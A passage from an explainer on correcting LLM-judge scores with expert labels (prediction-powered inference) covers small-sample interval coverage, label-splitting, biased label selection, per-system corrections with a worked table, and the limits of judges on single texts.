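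The same problem appears in translation, where Gao and colleagues compared systems that people had already scored. Intervals based only on one language model's scores were very narrow and contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on the human labels alone.

### Too few labels

With very few labels, the correction can give a margin of error that is too small. The developer has to estimate the best weight from the labels, but the usual method calculates the margin of error as if that weight were known exactly. Mani and colleagues proved that this method always gives a narrower interval than the labels alone, even when the judge is useless. In a test on protein structure data with 20 labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

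They recommend splitting the labels in half, using each half to set the weight for the other, and averaging the two results. This brought the coverage back up to that of the labels alone. The price is that the judge has to be slightly better before it helps. If the scores follow a bell curve and the judge has scored a very large pool, it needs a correlation of at least this much:

without splitting: 1 / √(n − 2)

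with splitting: 1 / √(n/2 − 2)

With 40 labels, the minimum is 0.16 without splitting and 0.24 with splitting. With 20 labels, it is 0.24 without splitting and 0.35 with splitting. A useless judge does little harm to the estimate itself, increasing its variance by about 5% when there are 40 labels and splitting is used. The main danger is that the interval looks more precise than it is.

Arawjo's software instead reduces the weight when there are few labels. Its minimum of 15 items applies to labels too, but Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system. Gao and colleagues found that the standard significance test can also give too many false findings when there are few labels. Their alternative repeatedly reverses the direction of randomly chosen differences between two systems, to see how often chance would produce a result as large as the one observed.

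If a judge matches the experts on all 30 labelled stories, the correction treats the judge as perfect, but a sample that small can't show that it is. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary stories for each system, one that the judge scores one step too high and one that it scores one step too low, and saying so in the report.

### Labels from the wrong texts

The calculation depends on the experts reading a random sample of the stories. If they read only the stories that the judge scored highest, they will find a larger error than in the rest of the pool, because some of those stories rank at the top because the judge overrated them. The correction would then subtract too much. Labels that the developer used to tune the judge make the correction too small, since the judge's errors on those texts are unusually small.

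Some developers try to avoid labels by removing a bias they assume the judge has, such as a preference for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that in one collection of summaries, people also gave longer ones higher scores, and adjusting for length made it harder to find the best summaries. The adjustment helped only when people didn't share the judge's preference.

### One correction for each system

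A judge's error can differ from one system to the next, so comparing systems requires a separate correction for each one. In this example, experts have read the same number of stories from each of two systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average for all stories | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Judge's error on the labelled sample | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Average after separate corrections | 3.2 | 3.5 |
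| Average after one shared correction of 0.9 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The shared correction lowers both averages by the same amount, so it cannot change the ranking. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, warn that sharing a correction between tasks causes bias if the judge's errors differ even slightly from task to task. Their method uses labels from other tasks to learn how experts' scores usually rise with the judge's, but still corrects each task with its own labels. The judge's errors can also vary within one system's output. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of the correction that allows different error rates for different groups of texts.

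Correcting each system's scores separately takes a lot of expert time. Five systems with 30 labels each need 150 readings, or about 38 hours at 15 minutes a story. Even then, if the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and each system's stories come from different prompts, the margin of error for the difference between two systems is about half a point.

Labelling both systems' stories for the same prompts usually narrows that margin. The judge's value then depends on how well the difference between its two scores for a prompt correlates with the difference between the experts' scores. A judge's scores could correlate well with the experts' across all the stories just because some prompts lead to better stories, yet give no indication of which system handled a given prompt better. Such a judge would save no labels in the comparison. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend choosing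 between judges by the square of the correlation between the differences, which is roughly the share of labels a judge saves.

Arawjo asks researchers to publish r² for each system and the effective number of labels. These two figures let others see how much of the result comes from the experts and how much from the judge. Arawjo also asks researchers to report the judge's exact version and prompt, and how they chose the labelled texts and recruited the readers.

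### The wrong panel, or a single story

Correcting judge scores with a panel's labels produces an accurate estimate of that panel's average opinion, even if its taste is poor or narrow. In the study of five-sentence stories, correcting the judges' scores with the general readers' labels would leave the AI stories ahead, while correcting them with the two experts' labels would put the human stories ahead. Both corrections would be equally sound statistically.

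None of these methods makes a judge reliable on a single text. Subtracting 0.9 from every score leaves the stories in the same order, so it can't help a developer choose the best draft or train a writing system. The developer could use the weight to predict an expert's score for each story, but with a correlation of 0.4 the typical error would be 0.92 points, compared with 1.0 for predicting the average for every story without using the judge.
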